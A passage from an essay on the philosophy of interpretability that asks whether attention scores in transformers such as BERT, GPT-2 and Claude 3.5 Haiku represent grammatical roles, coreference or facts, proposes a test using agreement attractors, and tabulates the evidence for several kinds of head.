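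In Dhayalkar's interpretation, queries and keys represent roles, and values represent fillers. A head retrieves the filler whose role best matches the query, and the residual stream stores the sum of what the heads retrieve. Attention most closely matches the binding of roles to fillers when different keys are nearly orthogonal, each query gives most of its weight to a few tokens, and normalisation keeps the vectors' geometry consistent. Otherwise the head mixes several fillers. Dhayalkar suggests that language models confuse variables and contradict themselves for this reason, but offers this as a theoretical perspective rather than an experimental result.

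On this view, the content is mainly in the keys and values, and the weight measures how strongly a role matches. But this description also fits a head with random parameters. Showing that a particular key represents the agent role would still require testing the head on passive sentences, in which the agent isn't the subject.

A weight that only controls what information moves might still represent an instruction, such as "take the information from 'tiger'". Yetman's conditions don't cover this case, because he limits them to representations of how things are. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks when a state that shapes what a system does is a representation and when it is only a trigger. For example, the heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen, but it would be strange to say they command the blood to do so.

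On her account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions. It must make a specific contribution to some outcome, so that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. It must also be able to produce the outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex can make the monkey grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object and the hand. That state represents grasping. A motor neuron in the spinal cord can make a muscle contract in only one way, so it is a trigger.

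An attention weight looks like a trigger by this test, because it multiplies a value vector by a number in every head and every sentence. One could object that the weight has different effects depending on the value vector. Ward discusses a similar objection about the heart, which could count as having many behaviours if beating 80 times a minute is a different behaviour from beating 90 times. She considers replying that either the purpose of the explanation or the part of the system that uses the state determines which behaviours are different. She admits that both replies have problems, but on either one, multiplying different vectors by 0.665 would normally be one behaviour.

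A better candidate is the signal that GPT-2's S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Mover Heads. One part of the signal is about the repeated name and the other is about that name's position. Each part shifts the prediction by a separate amount, so the signal's contribution is specific. When Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads, backup heads copied "Mary" in their place. If the backup heads respond to the same signal, it can produce the same outcome in more than one way, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. The signal also influences the attention scores and is not itself a score.

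Some philosophers who think of representations as signals hold almost the opposite view to Ward's. They think a signal is more like a command when the response to it is more fixed. Ward replies that these philosophers already assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is.

Even if attention weights are triggers, the scores could still describe the sentence. Ward allows that one state can both carry information and direct behaviour. A score could control the flow of information from "tiger" because "tiger" is the subject. Showing that attention routes information therefore doesn't rule out that the scores carry content.

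### Words in the text or things in the world

If a head tracks who did what to whom, its scores could be about the words "tiger" and "punched" or about a tiger and a punch. Williams introduces this problem with Bender and Koller's thought experiment, in which an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns the statistical patterns of their messages so well that it can take one speaker's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it has no way of representing coconuts.

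One response is that a model's internal states can mirror the world even if it has only seen text. Abdou and colleagues compared BERT's vectors for colour terms with a standard space of perceived colours and found a modest but statistically significant match: similar colours tended to have similar vectors. Williams warns that such matches are easy to find, and that they could be coincidences or could arise because the model mirrors something else that happens to mirror the world. For example, texts may use the words for similar colours in similar ways.

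He concludes that structural correspondences could give a language model content about the world, provided the model exploits them in a way that explains its success at a task. The right task is hard to find, since a model trained only on text seems to succeed or fail only at producing text.

For grammatical roles, it is safer to interpret attention scores as being about words than about the things the words refer to. Suppose a newspaper reports that the tiger punched the panther, when in fact the panther punched the tiger. A head that links "punched" to its subject, "tiger", has done what the model needs to predict the rest of the article. If the score were about the animals, we would have to call it an error, even though nothing in the model had gone wrong.

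The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to whether a banana is yellow are a harder case, because their scores fit both a fact about bananas and what people usually write about bananas. One could separate the two by testing false statements that many texts repeat and true statements that few texts mention. If the scores followed the common falsehoods, they would be better described as representing what people usually write. If they followed the truth, that would support the view that they represent facts about the world, although the model might also have learned from other texts which common claims are false.

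### What a linear format would exclude

Colin Klein accepts that language models represent things, but argues that they do so in a much simpler format than people. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, defines a format by the operations it allows and by what those operations leave unchanged. He distinguishes three families:

- Sublinear formats have no order. A set of words is an example, since it makes no sense to sort a set.
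- Linear formats, such as lists, put their elements in a single order.
- Supralinear formats have more structure. In a graph, for instance, each element can have connections to several others.

Klein thinks that human language requires supralinear formats and that transformers support linear ones at best. He is concerned with the residual stream, which changes as the model processes a text, not the fixed parameters. His talk on the same subject, *Transformers and the Format of Thought*, starts from the fact that language models need positional encoding. He describes the 2025 paper as an archived draft that he isn't entirely happy with and limits it to very simple language models, but he stands by its general argument.

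Klein points out that a picture of a graph isn't a graph in his sense, because it lacks the right operations. In software, for example, adding a connection to a graph automatically adds any missing elements. A head's table of attention scores also lacks such operations. The table can seem like a counterexample because it has a score for every pair of tokens, which resembles a graph with a connection between every two words, but the head uses it only to compute weights and mix values. No operation in the head follows a connection from "punched" to "tiger" and then another from "tiger" to its adjective.

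Several layers together may do more than a single head. One head can copy information from the adjective to "tiger", and a later head can pass it on to "punched", which has the same result as following two connections. Klein allows for "derived formats", in which simple structures and suitable procedures together behave like a more complex structure, as when a program builds a graph out of look-up tables. So whether several layers amount to a graph depends on whether they reliably preserve the right relations, and we can't tell that from a single head's scores.

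If Klein is right, a transformer doesn't contain a parse tree that it can inspect and rearrange as a tree. It could still have an attention score that represents "tiger" as the subject of "punched". Klein writes that transformers must in some sense represent facts about linguistic structure, and that his question is about the format of those representations. His argument would count against explaining a model's grammar the way we explain a person's, and only indirectly against content in the scores.

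### A test from error

If a score represents the subject, then a head that links the wrong words should lead the model to choose a verb that agrees with the wrong noun. Researchers can look for this mistake in sentences with an attractor, a noun placed between the subject and the verb to mislead the model. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the standard example, "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", not "is".

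In a generative model, the token that predicts the verb here is "cabinet" itself, so the attractor would be competing for its own attention. Adding "usually" avoids this, because the model then predicts the verb from "usually", which can attend to both nouns. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a head that usually gives subjects the highest score, and collect many sentences with attractors.
2. Separate the sentences in which the head favours the subject from those in which it favours the attractor, and compare how often the model chooses the wrong verb form.
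3. Where the head favours the attractor and the model is wrong, swap the two scores and check whether the model now chooses the right form.
4. Where both are right, swap the scores and check whether the model now makes the mistake.

Suppose the head favours the attractor in 100 of 1,000 sentences, and the model is wrong in 60 of those 100 but in only 45 of the other 900. The head's scores predict the errors, but they may not cause them. An earlier layer might have failed to mark "keys" as a possible subject, causing errors in this head and several others. If swapping the scores reduced the 60 errors to 10, the scores would have caused most of them. If it reduced them only to 55, the common cause would be more likely, or other heads might also be supplying the wrong noun.

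The swap also moves number information, since "keys" is plural and "cabinet" is singular. That alone could change the verb, even if the model didn't treat "cabinet" as the subject in any other way. The words the model writes after the verb provide a further check. If the score represents the subject, giving "cabinet" the higher score should produce a continuation suited to cabinets, such as "is made of oak". If the model writes "is lost", as one would say of keys, the score controls only the form of the verb. Two other swaps can serve as controls. Swapping the scores of "keys" and "cabinets" in "The keys to the cabinets usually" should leave the verb plural, and swapping the scores of "to" and "the" should have little effect.

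Published work covers parts of this test. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations impaired verb agreement. This shows that the model uses the information, but not that any head's scores determine which noun the information comes from. Timkey and Linzen's experiment on GPT-2's subject heads comes close to the fourth step.

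GPT-2's Name Mover Heads would suit the third step, because the model fairly often ranked the wrong name above the right one when the text had an extra sentence about Mary. One could raise the heads' scores for "Mary" and lower them for "John" in those failures, then count how many answers become correct.

### The four questions applied

The table applies the four questions to the main cases. "Shown in part" means the evidence is positive but doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. "Not shown" means relevant tests exist but don't support a positive answer. "Untested" means the relevant evidence is missing.

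| Question | Grammatical-role head | Coreference head | Topic attention | Attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score track the feature? | Shown in part. BERT's best head for direct objects far exceeds a fixed-distance rule, but might follow a flexible rule about position. | Shown in part. BERT's best head finds an antecedent for 65% of mentions, but might match words and their features. | Shown in part. Five models favour words of the same topic, but distance might explain it. | Not shown. Most heads still favour the first token when the text is random. |
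| Does a later step use it accordingly? | Not shown. Redirecting GPT-2's subject heads gave mixed to negative results. | Shown in part. Changing a few heads' weights in GPT-2 affects who "she" seems to be, but a stereotype might explain it. | Untested in trained models. | Not shown. The score limits the head's output, whatever the first token means. |
| Does that use explain robust behaviour? | Not shown. Penalising attention between linked words during training weakened BERT's grammar, but a trained model may not rely on it. | Not shown. Recency and stereotype explain many pronoun choices. | Untested. A one-layer model did almost as well with equal weights. | Not shown. Some models fail without their first tokens, but linebreaks can replace them. |
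| Can the score be wrong? | Untested. Sentences with attractors would be suitable. | Untested. Texts in which gender and reference conflict would be suitable. | Untested. It would need words whose topic depends on the text. | Untested. There is no relation between words to get wrong, but the score might wrongly switch a head off. |

The evidence in a column sometimes comes from different heads. BERT's coreference head passed the tracking test, but the evidence about use comes from GPT-2 heads that researchers chose for their effect on a gender stereotype. Together, the two results don't show that any one head both tracks coreference and uses it.

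GPT-2's Name Mover Heads don't fit any of the table's columns, but there is stronger evidence about how the model uses their scores than there is for any head in the table. If those scores have content, it is probably about which name the text hasn't repeated, not about who receives the drink.
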